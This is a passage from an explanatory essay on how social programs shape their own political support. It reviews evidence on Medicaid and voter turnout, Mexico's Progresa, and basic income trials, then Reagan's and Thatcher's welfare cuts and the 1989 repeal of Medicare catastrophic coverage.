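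The expansion reduced the share of adults without insurance in poor counties of expanding states by about 10 percentage points. Voter registration in those counties rose 2.7 points more than in richer counties for the 2014 election and 3.9 points more for 2016. As a check, the two political scientists assigned a pretend expansion to 27 states at random and repeated this 1,000 times. Only 3.2 percent of the trials produced a registration effect as large as the real one in 2014, and only 1.4 percent in 2016.

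Turnout responded less. In 2014 it rose by 4 points in the simplest comparison, but after adjusting for local conditions the estimate fell to 2.4 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. In 2016 the estimate was −0.2 points, with a margin of error of little more than a point either way, so it is much stronger evidence of no effect than Oregon's figure for 2010. The results also count against the idea that Medicaid raises turnout only in presidential years, since the estimates show a rise in the 2014 midterm but not in the 2016 presidential election.

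Registration may have lasted because people didn't have to do anything to stay registered. A person who fills in a voter form while applying for Medicaid in 2014 is normally still registered in 2016. Clinton and Sances found that the whole gain in registration had occurred by 2014, which fits this explanation better than it fits a growing interest in politics.

The border estimates are so much larger than Oregon's that the two are hard to reconcile. If insurance coverage rises by 10 points and registration by 3, that is 30 new registrations for every 100 newly insured people. Oregon had about 2 for every 100 people enrolled, and even the top of the confidence interval was below 6. Enrollment alone is therefore unlikely to explain the border results. Advocacy groups ran registration drives alongside the expansion and may have reached people who gained no insurance. Publicity about the law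 may also have led people to register, or states may have differed in some way that affected poor counties more than rich ones. County totals do not show which people registered.

The expansion could also have led opponents of the law to vote, a thermostatic response. Clinton and Sances reasoned that these opponents were mostly wealthier and already insured, so their votes should appear in richer counties. They found little overall change there. In Republican-leaning counties, however, participation rose in 2014, and the increase was not concentrated where many people were eligible. Some of it may have come from people who disliked the program.

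The 2016 result matters most for entrenchment because Donald Trump was then campaigning to repeal the law that had paid for the Medicaid expansion. Campbell found that older Americans wrote more letters when Social Security was in danger, but new Medicaid recipients did not vote in greater numbers when their insurance was threatened. They may not have known that their coverage depended on the law, since states run Medicaid and often give it their own name. They may also have doubted that Trump would win or keep his promise.

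### The dispute over Mexico's cash transfers

Voters might reward the party in power for a benefit even if they would do nothing to protect the program. Mexico's Progresa, begun in 1997, paid mothers in poor rural families an average of $35 a month, about a quarter of the family's income, if their children attended school and the family kept its medical appointments. The program reached 2.6 million households by 2000.

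The government had designed Progresa to make it hard for politicians to buy votes with it. A published formula determined which villages and families qualified. A new agency paid the money without going through state governors, and leaflets told families that their benefits did not depend on supporting any party. An earlier antipoverty fund had been better at winning votes for the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which had governed Mexico for about seventy years, than at reducing poverty.

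To evaluate the program, officials randomly chose which of a group of eligible villages in seven states would join early. In *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, De La O (2013) used this random assignment to study the 2000 presidential election. She found that early enrollment raised turnout by 7 percent and the PRI's vote share by 9 percent, while support for the opposition did not change. She concluded that the program had brought PRI sympathizers to the polls but had not converted opponents. Earlier surveys had pointed to conversion, but De La O argued that recipients might tell interviewers they supported the government when they had not voted for it or had not voted at all.

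In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) reanalyzed the same experiment with corrected data and found no effect on support for the incumbent party. In an earlier version of the paper, they traced the original finding to a coding error in two observations and an unconventional method of analysis, and reported that correcting either one made the effect disappear. They also ran a large randomized experiment on Mexico's public health insurance and again found no effect.

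Their theoretical objection is that voters have little reason to thank the governing party for a program whose rules leave it no discretion and which the other parties also supported. They add that opposition legislators would be foolish to vote for a program that made them lose elections. De La O thinks that a government can still claim credit for a program that works, and has more chances to do so the longer people have been enrolled.

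Other reanalyses have not settled the matter. Baranovsky, Liaqat and Xu found that the original result lost significance when they dropped two kinds of unusual observation, but regained it when they estimated a few missing values. A result this sensitive to such choices is weak support for either side. Niño-Zarazúa and Filipovich, in *Campaign externalities, programmatic spending, and voting preferences in rural Mexico*, found no electoral effect in 2000 or 2012 and a negative effect in the close 2006 election. Elsewhere, however, a 2021 meta-analysis by Araújo found that such programs generally help incumbents, according to Economy of Francesco's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*.

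Villages that joined the program late were also receiving payments, or expecting them, by the time of the election. The experiment therefore measures only how extra months in the program affected the vote, and no correction to the data can change that. If the first payment, or the promise of one, won over voters equally in every village, the difference between early and late villages would be zero, even though the program had affected the vote.

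### Cash without conditions

Two more recent experiments gave people money unconditionally. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people a basic income of €560 a month. They did not have to look for work and kept the money if they found a job. Participation was mandatory, so the trial did not depend on volunteers. The payment was close to the basic unemployment benefit it replaced, so for people who stayed out of work the main change was that they no longer had to satisfy an official every month.

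Salomo Hirvonen, Jerome Schafer and Janne Tukiainen found that the basic income raised turnout in the April 2017 municipal elections by about 3 percentage points. The increase was larger among people who vote only occasionally, and it persisted in national elections after the payments ended. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to interpretive effects, because recipients who no longer had to justify themselves to officials trusted political institutions more.

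The American trial changed people's incomes far more. For three years, beginning in 2020, the nonprofit OpenResearch paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, and paid a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. David Broockman and colleagues, in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024), found little effect on whether recipients voted or on their political views. This is evidence against the theory that poor people vote less simply because they lack money. It is weaker evidence about policy feedback, because the payments came from a private organization and so gave recipients no public program to protect or government to thank.

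### How program design could explain the differences

The small rise in turnout in Oregon, the larger one in Finland and the lack of any in the American cash trial are consistent if how a program operates matters more than how much it pays. Enrolling in Medicaid gives people an occasion to register to vote, while receiving a monthly transfer from a nonprofit does not. The Oregon experiment had already shown that Medicaid reduced medical debt, almost eliminated the risk of ruinous bills and lessened depression, and these benefits should have continued after the 2008 election. An effect that comes from filling in a form at the right moment could fade more easily, although Baicker and Finkelstein are puzzled that the turnout effect was so brief, since people who have voted once tend to vote again.

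How officials treat people may explain some negative results. If supervision by caseworkers discourages people from voting, turnout should rise when fewer people are supervised. Dave and colleagues, whose work Baicker and Finkelstein review, found that turnout among low-income women did rise after American states restricted cash welfare in the 1990s, though only in presidential elections. The reforms also pushed many of these women into jobs, which could also have raised their turnout.

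Besides conveying respect or stigma, some programs disrupt people's lives in ways that may affect whether they vote. In the Moving to Opportunity experiment, American officials used a lottery to offer some families in public housing help moving to less poor neighborhoods. The political scientist Claudine Gay found that the offer reduced voting, and suggested that families had lost touch with the neighbors and relatives who used to draw them into politics.

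Medicaid is also less recognizable as a federal benefit than Social Security. Several states ran the expansion under a local name, and Kentucky's Democratic governor played down its connection with Obama's law. Recipients therefore have less reason to link their insurance with voting in congressional elections.

These explanations came after the results, and the programs differ in so many ways that almost any pattern of results could have been explained. Finland's trial comes closest to a real test of program design, because for people who remained unemployed it changed the conditions of the payment more than the amount. A better test would enroll everyone in the same program and vary only one feature, such as whether staff offer a voter registration form.

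### Votes and the survival of programs

Votes for a governing party and the survival of its programs often diverge. In Uruguay, as De La O notes, Manacorda and colleagues found that a cash transfer continued to win support for the governing party after the program had ended. In Mexico, the PRI lost the presidency in 2000, whatever effect Progresa had on its vote, but the winning party kept the program in the countryside and extended it to towns, and by 2003 it had reached the cities.

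Kentucky elected Matt Bevin governor in 2015 after he campaigned to roll back the state's Medicaid expansion, one of the most successful in the country. Two years later, he had not fully done so. Turnout among recipients would have been a poor predictor of the program's fate, since they did not prevent Bevin's election, yet the program survived.

Surveys about repeal come closer than turnout studies to measuring whether people will defend a program. In *Policy Effects, Partisanship, and Elections*, Sances and Clinton estimate that living in a state that expanded Medicaid made people 2.2 percentage points less likely to favor repealing the health law. According to a Russell Sage Foundation summary of their research, only political independents changed their minds. But people who tell an interviewer they oppose repeal may still not contact a member of Congress. Studies of recipients also miss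 other defenders of Medicaid, including governors whose budgets depend on the federal money.

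## Reagan's and Thatcher's attempts to cut the welfare state

Higher turnout among recipients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to survive. A more direct test of a program's durability is whether it survives under a government that wants to cut it. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson compared two such governments, those of Margaret Thatcher, who took office in Britain in 1979, and Ronald Reagan, who took office in the United States in 1981. Both blamed social spending for their countries' economic troubles, and both faced weakened unions and demoralized opponents on the left. Thatcher also had a disciplined majority in Parliament, whereas Reagan had to win votes in a Democratic-controlled House of Representatives.

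Many political scientists attributed the growth of the welfare state to the strength of unions and left-wing parties. If they were right, programs should have shrunk quickly once those backers were weak. Pierson found that most did not, and he credits much of this to the constituencies the programs had created. Results varied greatly among programs, and he uses those differences as his main evidence about what protects a program.

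### Cuts now and cuts later

Pierson counts a government as successful at retrenchment if it reduces spending, turns a program into a minimal safety net for the poor, or makes later cuts easier. He calls direct cuts "programmatic retrenchment" and changes that make later cuts easier "systemic retrenchment." A government can pursue the second kind by lowering taxes so that its successors have less to spend, by weakening the groups that defend programs, or by handing decisions to local authorities that compete to keep taxes low. It can also encourage private provision in the hope that voters will come to care less about public programs.

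Pierson found one important success of this sort in Reagan's tax laws of 1981 and 1986. Inflation had been pushing people into higher tax brackets, which raised revenue without a vote in Congress. Once Congress indexed the brackets to prices, it had to vote openly to raise much of that revenue.

Direct cuts are riskier, since recipients notice a loss more than taxpayers notice a saving. Governments have three main ways to limit the reaction:

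- They can hide the loss, for example by changing an indexing formula, by cutting payments to hospitals that then charge patients more, or by delaying the effect for years.
- They can divide recipients. Thatcher's government stopped students from claiming income support during vacations, and Reagan's excluded strikers from food stamps.
- They can compensate some of the losers, usually by exempting current recipients or subsidizing a private alternative.

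Hidden cuts save little at first, and a later government can stop them. Compensating people for cuts uses up the savings and can create new grievances. When Congress corrected an error in Social Security's indexing in 1977, it gave transitional benefits to people close to retirement. Those who just missed the cutoff, known as "notch babies," organized to demand the same treatment.

### Pensions in the United States

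In 1980 Social Security replaced about 66 percent of a retired couple's former earnings, compared with 47 percent for public pensions in Britain, according to Pierson (1992) in *“Policy Feedbacks” and Political Change*. A government looking for savings therefore had more to cut in the United States.

In the spring of 1981 Social Security's reserve was running low, and Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, saw a chance to reduce the federal deficit. The administration proposed cuts of about $45 billion. The largest, due to start the following January, would have lowered pensions by 25 percent for people who retired early and given some 1.4 million people only months to change their plans. Pierson describes an immediate outcry. The Senate, where Reagan's party had a majority, voted 96 to 0 against any "unfair" or "precipitous" cuts.

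Two years later Congress did cut Social Security. By then the reserve was nearly exhausted, so blocking a bill no longer protected recipients. Reagan had set up a commission, with some members chosen by the Democratic Speaker of the House and the Republican leader of the Senate. Some of the commissioners negotiated a compromise with Reagan's aides. The 1983 amendments brought forward planned tax increases and delayed the annual inflation adjustment by six months. They also made up to half of benefits taxable for single people with incomes above $25,000 and couples with incomes above $32,000. Congress did not index these thresholds, so inflation would push more retirees over them every year. The amendments also raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67 gradually, starting in 2000, which spared anyone then over about 45.

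Most of the long-term savings came from lower benefits, even though contemporaries saw the law as a compromise in which Reagan had given up the most. Stockman had wanted immediate savings and had no interest in "solving some other guy's problem in 2010," but the cuts that passed were largely the long-term kind he had dismissed.

Without a crisis in Social Security's reserve, further attempts to cut the program failed. In 1985 Senate Republicans passed a budget that froze its inflation adjustment for a year, by 50 votes to 49, but Reagan abandoned them and agreed with House Democrats to protect Social Security in return for more defense spending. After the stock market crash of October 1987, he offered to negotiate over everything in the budget except Social Security.

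### Pensions in Britain

Britain had two state pensions. The Basic Pension paid a flat rate, and the State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS) added an amount that depended on wages. Parliament had created SERPS only in the mid-1970s, and it did not yet pay significant pensions. Employers who ran their own pension schemes could take their workers out of SERPS and pay lower contributions.

Thatcher's government started with the Basic Pension. Since 1973 the pension had risen each year with wages or prices, whichever grew faster, but in 1980 Parliament tied it to prices alone. If wages grow 2 percent a year faster than prices, then after forty years a pension linked to wages is worth 1.02⁴⁰, or about 2.2, times its original real value. A pension linked to prices only keeps its original real value, so it is worth 55 percent less than the wage-linked pension. Ministers could still truthfully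 say that they had protected the pension's value, and Pierson notes that British pensioners had no organization like AARP to explain what they were losing.

The State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS) was harder to cut quietly. In 1985 the government proposed to abolish it and make workers and employers pay into private pensions instead. Men under 40 and women under 35 would have lost all their SERPS benefits. Ministers expected unions to object, but employers did too, because they would have had to help fund existing state pensions while also paying into the new private ones, at an estimated cost to them of £1.5 billion to £2 billion a year. Insurers did not want customers with low or irregular earnings. They also feared that a Labour government would undo the reform, as the party's leader had promised.

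The government retreated and, in the Social Security Act of 1986, kept SERPS but made it much less generous. According to Pierson, the new formula paid 20 percent of qualifying earnings instead of 25 percent, averaged those earnings over a whole career instead of the best twenty years, and gave a surviving spouse half the pension instead of all of it. A woman whose qualifying earnings averaged £10,000 in her best twenty years and £8,000 over her career would have received £1,600 a year instead of £2,500. Her widower would have received £800 a year instead of £2,500.

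The act also offered workers who left SERPS for a private pension a bonus of 2 percent of earnings until 1993. By the end of 1990, 4 million people had taken out personal pensions, three-quarters of them in their mid-thirties or younger. The National Audit Office expected the reform to cost the government £5.9 billion more in lost revenue by 1993 than it saved on SERPS. Thatcher had accepted a larger short-term deficit to make the private system hard to reverse.

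The figures Pierson reports for the two countries show cuts of quite different sizes:

| Pension | Before the cuts or without them | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security, share of a low earner's wages replaced | 63.8% (1985) | 51% (2030, projected) |
| Social Security, share of an average earner's wages replaced | 40.9% (1985) | 35.8% (2030, projected) |
| Basic Pension for a married pensioner, per week, 1988 | £79.90 | £65.90 |
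| Spending on SERPS in 2021, projected | £16.4 billion | £7.1 billion |

### Why age and private alternatives mattered

Pierson's explanation is that Thatcher inherited a young scheme, SERPS, that already had a private competitor. Because SERPS had built up few commitments, the double-payment problem was much smaller than in the United States, but it was growing. John Major, then a junior minister, told Parliament in 1986 that "every year of delay leaves people clocking up expensive rights."

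The right to leave SERPS also made a radical change look modest. The government made staying in SERPS much less attractive, but SERPS and employers' schemes both continued after 1986, and the new personal pensions looked like one more way to leave. An American president who wanted the same result would have had to create a right to leave Social Security, which the public would have noticed.

The difference between the two countries may instead reflect a British prime minister's power to pass almost anything. Pierson replies that a government with that much power also has no one to share the blame with, and the collapse of the 1985 proposal to abolish SERPS supports him. But Britain and the United States differed in both the age of their schemes and their political institutions, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. The contrast within Britain is more informative, because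 the same ministers, with the same majority, failed to abolish SERPS and then halved its future cost by a less visible route.

The British government reversed price indexing in 2011 and again began raising the Basic Pension at least in line with earnings, but by then pensioners had been falling behind for three decades.

### The sale of council houses

In 1979 some 30 percent of British households rented from a local council, while little more than 1 percent of Americans lived in public housing. Thatcher's government broke up the council housing program by giving tenants something better than they had, even though such a large program should have been well protected.

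The Housing Act of 1980 gave anyone who had rented a council home for three years the right to buy it at a discount, at first of up to 50 percent. At the maximum discount, a tenant could buy a £20,000 house for £10,000. The taxpayers who had financed the house lost the other £10,000, but they received no bill for it, and the proceeds helped the government hold taxes down. People who might have needed a council home ten years later also lost, but few of them could have known it. The sales thus reversed the usual pattern of retrenchment, in which losses are concentrated and gains are thinly spread.

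Pierson reports that councils sold almost 1.5 million homes in about a decade. Owner-occupiers rose from 54.7 percent of households in 1978 to 65.4 percent in 1988, while council tenants fell from 31.7 to 24.9 percent. The government also cut its subsidies to councils, and rents rose by about 40 percent in real terms between 1979 and 1984. Tenants who could afford to buy had good reason to leave, and those who remained were increasingly poor. The share of tenants who needed help with their rent grew from 40 to 65 percent in nine years.

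Tenants who bought their council homes became a constituency for the new arrangement, because they had an asset to defend and benefited from mortgage tax relief. In 1983 the Labour Party promised to end the discounts and let councils buy homes back. After a heavy defeat, it dropped its opposition to the sales. Restoring the old system would have meant taking houses from their owners or paying full price for them.

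However, the policy did not create its own popularity, since about 85 percent of voters already supported sales in 1979, before the act. Pierson also doubts that the sales won the Conservatives many votes. The feedback came mainly from the difficulty of undoing them. A later scheme shows how much the discount mattered. From 1988 tenants could vote to replace the council with a private landlord, under rules that counted abstentions as votes in favor. Tenants gained no asset from the switch and risked higher rents. In one London ballot, 4 of 217 tenants supported it.

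Reagan had little public housing to sell, so he cut new construction instead. Starts on new subsidized housing fell by more than 80 percent between 1982 and 1986. Existing tenants kept their homes, and the people who would have moved into the unbuilt housing did not know the cuts had affected them. Housing assistance was also not an entitlement, so its supporters had to persuade Congress to authorize money for it every year.

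### Income support

Pierson found that programs for everyone did not consistently outlast programs for the poor, although many writers on the welfare state expect them to because the middle class will defend them. In Britain, unemployment benefit went to insured workers whatever their income, yet the government made at least seventeen significant changes to it between 1979 and 1988, most of them unfavorable to claimants. It ended an earnings-related supplement, began to tax the benefit and tightened the conditions for receiving it. The share of unemployed people who depended on means-tested assistance rose from 52 percent in 1980–81 to 74 percent in 1986–87.

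Unemployed people were a weak constituency because most of them hoped to leave it soon, and workers in secure jobs did not expect to join it. Unions were the only lasting defenders of unemployment benefits, and they were losing power. The older theory that the welfare state depends on organized labor does explain the outcome in this case.

Child Benefit, a payment for every child, survived several plans to tax it or restrict it to the poor. Parents are easier to identify than the future unemployed, and Thatcher apparently feared the reaction from middle-class families and her own members of Parliament. Instead, the government raised the payment by less than inflation in 1985 and froze it for three years from 1988. Its real value fell by almost 14 percent between 1979 and 1989, while tax allowances for adults rose by 25 percent.

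Some programs for the poor grew, including Family Credit in Britain and the Earned Income Tax Credit in the United States, which both supplemented the wages of low-paid parents. Many conservatives liked a benefit that rewarded work, though some of Reagan's top aides opposed such supplements.

### The dispute over the size of the cuts

In both countries, social spending kept roughly the same share of the economy through the 1980s. In the book's chapter *The impact of conservative governments*, Pierson concludes that neither government sharply curtailed it, although program cuts generally went further in Britain. He also finds that public opinion shifted in a way that made further British cuts harder. The same shift would occur if people simply wanted more spending when governments cut it, as the thermostatic model of opinion predicts, so it does not prove that the programs had generated new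 support.

Total spending is also a poor measure of how well a program protects people. If 1 million unemployed people receive £50 a week, the program costs £50 million a week. If unemployment doubles and the government halves the benefit, the cost is the same. British unemployment rose from 5 percent to 12.5 percent between 1979 and 1983, so total spending could easily have stayed the same while each claimant received substantially less.

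Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme therefore measured entitlements instead. In *New Politics and Class Politics in the Context of Austerity and Globalization* (2003), they calculated the share of a worker's wage that social insurance would replace during sickness, after an industrial accident or in unemployment, in 18 countries from 1975 to 1995. They found that a long rise in these entitlements had turned into a decline, with major cuts in several countries, including Britain. Cuts were less likely when left-wing parties were in government, which counts against Pierson's view that the old partisan conflict had lost much of its importance. The evidence on unemployment insurance is less of a challenge to Pierson, because he also found that program easy to cut.

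Podestà (2018), in *Was Pierson right?*, objects that both sides compared these countries only with their own past. Benefits might have fallen in the 1980s under any government. He used the synthetic control method to estimate what would have happened without Thatcher and Reagan. For each country, this method finds a weighted average of other countries that tracked it before the new government took office, then compares the two afterward. He applied it to social spending per person, the generosity of benefits, government revenue and union membership, and concluded that neither leader had substantially altered the welfare state.

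Podestà's result and Korpi and Palme's can both be true, because entitlements may have fallen a good deal but not much further than they would have under someone else. Podestà's test also leaves out housing, because the data series were too short, although housing was among the programs Pierson found most damaged.

### Erosion through unchanged rules

Jacob Hacker raised a different objection in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). He accepted that most American programs had survived attempts to cut them, but argued that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, because jobs, families and private insurance had changed while the programs' rules stayed the same. He called this drift, and argued that opponents of the welfare state had often encouraged it by blocking updates to the programs.

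In the simplest form of drift, inflation reduces the value of a fixed benefit without anyone voting for a cut. A benefit of $400 a month loses half its value if prices double. The American welfare program Aid to Families with Dependent Children had no automatic adjustment for inflation. States set the payments, and the real value of those payments had long been falling when Reagan took office.

Hacker's argument implies that the many stages at which supporters can stop a bill in Congress protect the text of the law, but protect the value of benefits only if the law adjusts them automatically, as Social Security has done since the 1970s. If a program's benefits are not indexed, its opponents need only use the same stages to block increases. Counting only repealed laws as reversals therefore overstates how well programs resist them.

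### Whether voters punish cuts

Pierson's account depends on politicians' fear of voters, but Reagan won reelection in 1984 and Thatcher won in 1983 and 1987. Klaus Armingeon and Nathalie Giger examined elections in wealthy democracies from 1980 to 2003 in *Conditional Punishment* (2008). They found that governments that had cut benefits were not systematically more likely to lose votes than those that had not. Whether voters punished cuts depended above all on whether the cuts became an issue in the election campaign.

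This finding is weaker evidence against Pierson than it seems. If politicians avoid the cuts voters would punish most and hide many of the rest, researchers will mostly observe politically safe cuts. Stockman's proposal never became law, so it does not appear in the data as a cut that voters punished. The finding does suggest that losing a benefit turns people against a government only if someone makes it a political issue.

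### The winter fuel payment

In a recent example from Britain, the government cut a benefit openly. The winter fuel payment gave almost every pensioner household £200 or £300 a year toward heating. In July 2024, weeks after Labour took office, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, restricted it in England and Wales to pensioners on means-tested benefits. The number of recipients fell from about 11 million to about 1.5 million, for a saving of roughly £1.4 billion a year. In September the House of Commons voted 348 to 228 against blocking the change.

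The government had chosen a cut that took effect before the next winter, and people could tell when it happened, how much they lost and which minister was responsible. It also set the eligibility threshold so low that single pensioners with little more than £11,000 a year could lose the whole payment. After poor results in the May 2025 local elections, the government announced that it would partly reverse the cut. The following winter, it restored the payment to pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, about 9 million people, and recovered it through the tax system from about 2 million with higher incomes. Roughly £450 million of the annual saving remained.

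Labour was losing support for many other reasons, so the elections do not show how many votes it lost because of the cut. The comparison with Thatcher's 1980 cut is more informative. By 1988 price indexing was costing a married pensioner £14 a week, or £728 a year, more than twice the largest winter fuel payment even before adjusting for inflation. Thatcher's government made that cut with little opposition, while a smaller, more visible cut forced Labour to back down in less than a year despite its large majority. Labour's revised plan separated the wealthiest pensioners from the rest and did not give them their money back.

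## Programs repealed although people were receiving them

Reagan and Thatcher found it easier to shrink programs than to abolish them. Yet in 1989 Congress repealed benefits for older Americans, the best organized recipients in the country. The benefits came from the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, the largest expansion of Medicare since the program began in 1965. The act passed the House 328 to 72 and the Senate 86 to 11, according to California Healthline's *When Health Repeal Was Catastrophic*. The repeal came sixteen months later, after many of the people the act covered revolted against it.

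### The new benefits and the surtax

Before the act, Medicare did not cap a patient's share of the bills. Under the old rules, at 1989 rates, a hospital patient would have paid the first $560, nothing more through day 60, and then $140 a day for the next 30 days. A 90-day stay would have cost the patient $560 + 30 × $140 = $4,760, compared with $560 under the act.

From 1990, the act would also limit what patients paid toward covered doctors' charges to $1,370 a year. From 1991, Medicare would pay half the cost of prescription drugs above $600 a year, rising to 80 percent by 1993. Christensen and Kasten (1988) of the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988* that about 22 percent of enrollees would receive higher benefits in any one year once all the provisions were in place. The act did little about long-term care in nursing homes, which could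 cost a family far more than a hospital stay.

Reagan insisted that Medicare enrollees pay for all of this themselves. Congress agreed, partly because older people's average income was no longer far below that of workers. But many older people were still poor, so Congress rejected his plan to charge every enrollee the same amount. A flat premium, $4 a month in 1989, would cover 37 percent of the cost, and an income-related "supplemental premium" would cover the rest.

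The supplemental premium was a surtax on income tax. In 1989 the rate was 15 percent for anyone eligible for Medicare who owed at least $150 in income tax, with a maximum of $800 per person. A retiree who owed $2,000 in income tax would pay another $300, and one who owed about $5,300 or more would pay the full $800. The rate was scheduled to rise to 28 percent by 1993, and the maximum to $1,050. Enrollees could not avoid the surtax by declining the new benefits.

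### Who gained and who paid

Many enrollees already had much of the protection the act offered. About 62 percent had private "medigap" insurance, which pays bills that Medicare leaves to the patient, and another 10 percent had Medicaid. The remaining 28 percent had only Medicare, and they tended to be poorer, older and sicker than people with medigap policies. Christensen and Kasten estimated that people in this group with very long hospital stays would save more than $6,500 each on average under the act, but such patients made up only about 0.2 percent of all enrollees in any one year.

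Moon, in *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, concluded that the 70 percent of enrollees with the lowest incomes would have come out ahead. The losses fell on the rest. Consider a retired engineer of 65 who owes enough income tax to pay the maximum. The Congressional Budget Office's *Subsidies Under Medicare and the Potential for Disenrollment* (1989) gives the figures for someone in his position:

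| | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat premium | $48 | $59 |
| Surtax | $800 | $850 |
| Total new cost | $848 | $909 |
| Expected value of the new benefits | $47 | $139 |
| Estimated price of equivalent private insurance | $71 | $221 |

The expected value is an average over people of his age, most of whom would claim nothing extra in a given year. Insurance is usually worth somewhat more to people than its expected value, because it protects them from a ruinous bill. But he could have had the same protection in 1990 for about a quarter of the price. If his former employer already paid for a policy covering these bills, he gained even less. The act required some employers to pass their savings on to retirees, but he could not be sure of receiving them. Judging by the agency's figures, more than a quarter of those who would owe the surtax in 1990 had employer-paid coverage of this kind.

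Only 5.6 percent of enrollees would pay the maximum surtax in 1989, but 41 percent would owe some. In 1990 about 30 percent would pay more for the new benefits than a private insurer would have charged.

Even after the act, the engineer could expect lifetime benefits from Medicare as a whole worth $1,323 a year more than the premiums and payroll taxes he and his employers paid. Before the act, the difference would have been $2,135. The act therefore cut his subsidy by more than a third. He probably did not know he received the subsidy, but he would learn of the cut from a new charge on his tax return.

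Congress made matters worse by collecting premiums before the more expensive benefits began, in order to build up a reserve. Only the hospital and related benefits started in 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Benefit Repeal to Boost Costs for Some* (1989), fewer than about 500,000 of Medicare's 33 million beneficiaries, or 1.5 percent, spent more than 60 days in the hospital each year. Most enrollees paid the new monthly premium that year without receiving anything they would notice. The limit on doctors' bills and the drug benefit never took effect, so Congress mostly repealed benefits that people had not begun to receive.

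### The revolt of 1989

AARP's national office had lobbied hard for the act. By August 1989 many of its members were openly rebelling against it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with the Protests Over the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act* (1989). Heritage, a conservative research group, was campaigning against the surtax, but the angry letters and phone calls it described were real. The committee that James Roosevelt had used to raise money to defend Social Security also fought the surtax.

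That month, protesters in Chicago confronted Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee responsible for taxes. A woman climbed onto the hood of his car, and television cameras filmed him fleeing down the street on foot. Jan Schakowsky, who later entered Congress, told the National Journal that the protest "made every member feel vulnerable," though she had helped organize it and so had reason to stress its importance. GAO's *Medicare Catastrophic Act* (1989) records that Rostenkowski had already asked Congress's auditors on July 27 for ways to revise the program or phase it out, so congressional leaders were looking for alternatives before the confrontation.

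They first hoped to make the act cheaper. In April, Lloyd Bentsen, the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, wrote that the surtax was expected to produce a surplus of more than $9 billion by 1993, over twice the original projection, and that Congress could lower it if the new estimates held up. But by August there was much less room for a tax cut, because the estimated five-year cost of the benefits was reportedly rising toward $45 billion, from the $30.8 billion Christensen and Kasten had given.

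Bentsen's committee then considered letting people opt out. The Congressional Budget Office explained that this would be difficult because, if the new benefits were a separate voluntary program, 30 to 40 percent of enrollees might leave at first, including most of those who owed the surtax. The flat premium had covered only 37 percent of the cost. If everyone who owed the surtax left, the premium would have to rise to about 2.7 times its level (1 ÷ 0.37), even if the people who stayed were no sicker than those who left. They probably would be sicker, and each increase would drive out more healthy people.

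The committee's compromise avoided this problem by requiring anyone who opted out to give up Medicare's coverage of doctors' bills as well. Because general taxes paid about 75 percent of the basic cost of that coverage, the agency expected fewer than 2 percent of enrollees to opt out. The program would have kept its funding, but nearly everyone angry about the surtax would still have been paying it.

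In September several senators, with White House support, vowed not to repeal the act. In October the House voted to repeal it and the Senate voted to remove most of its benefits, according to a contemporary press report reproduced in ACA Signups' *FLASHBACK*. On November 22 Congress settled on repeal and promised refunds to anyone who had already paid some of the surtax.

Congress could have kept the hospital benefits that people were already receiving. Heritage pointed out in *The Medicare Tax Revolt of 1989* that the flat premium alone would have paid for them. Congress canceled the benefits anyway, which suggests that their few users could exert little pressure.

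Congress did keep the act's requirement that Medicaid pay Medicare's premiums and patient charges for poor enrollees who did not otherwise qualify for Medicaid. These enrollees had little political power, but their benefits lasted because few people had a reason to attack them. Federal and state taxpayers bore the cost, and no group of retirees received a bill for it.

### Why organized seniors attacked a benefit for seniors

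Older Americans who had fought cuts to Social Security were now fighting a program intended for them. Both campaigns fit Campbell's finding that older people react to threats in proportion to what they stand to lose. In 1989 those who stood to lose were better-off retirees, who generally had more political experience and could also draw on the habits and organizations that had grown up around Social Security.

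The people who would have gained most were hard to organize. Nobody knows in advance that they will spend 90 days in the hospital, and patients who stay that long are seldom well enough to attend a public meeting. Many older people with low incomes would have gained a little on average, but they could not observe an average gain, while the engineer knew exactly what he would owe.

Financing probably mattered more than the benefits. Current workers' taxes pay for most Social Security pensions, so retirees can defend their pensions without paying for them. The 1988 act charged retirees, and more than 60 percent of the money was to come from a minority of them. In 2003 Congress added another drug benefit to Medicare, this time funded mostly from general taxes, and it has lasted. The comparison is imperfect because people could decline the 2003 benefit and private insurers ran it.

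The opposition centered on the surtax, and Moon traced the backlash to the size of the premium. People could have wanted the same or even greater protection and still refused to pay $848 for it. The protest might also have been a thermostatic response to the expansion of Medicare, but that would not explain the focus on the surtax.

### Ways in which programs undermine themselves

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver proposed three mechanisms of self-undermining feedback. A policy may impose losses that organized groups did not foresee. Because voters weigh losses more heavily than gains, politicians may then benefit from drawing attention to these losses. Finally, dissatisfaction may lead experts and interest groups to develop alternatives that politicians can propose in place of the program.

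The 1988 act is a strong example of unexpected losses. Heritage later argued in *The Last Time Congress Reformed Health Care* that most members of Congress had not understood what the surtax would cost their constituents. New alternatives mattered less because the obvious alternative was the old system of Medicare and medigap policies, which most enrollees still had.

Daniel Béland, Campbell and Weaver have since sorted feedback into five types, each of which can support a program or weaken it.

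| Type of effect | Supports the program when | Weakens the program when |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | People have adapted to it and leaving would be expensive | Leaving is cheap or the program's returns are falling |
| Social and political | Recipients are organized and would lose a lot | The program harms organized groups or divides its supporters |
| Informational | The public thinks recipients deserve help and hears of few alternatives | The program has visible failures or stigmatized recipients |
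| Fiscal | An earmarked tax covers the cost | The earmarked money runs short or costs squeeze other spending |
| Administrative | A capable agency or group of providers wants it to continue | The agency cannot do the job or does not want it |

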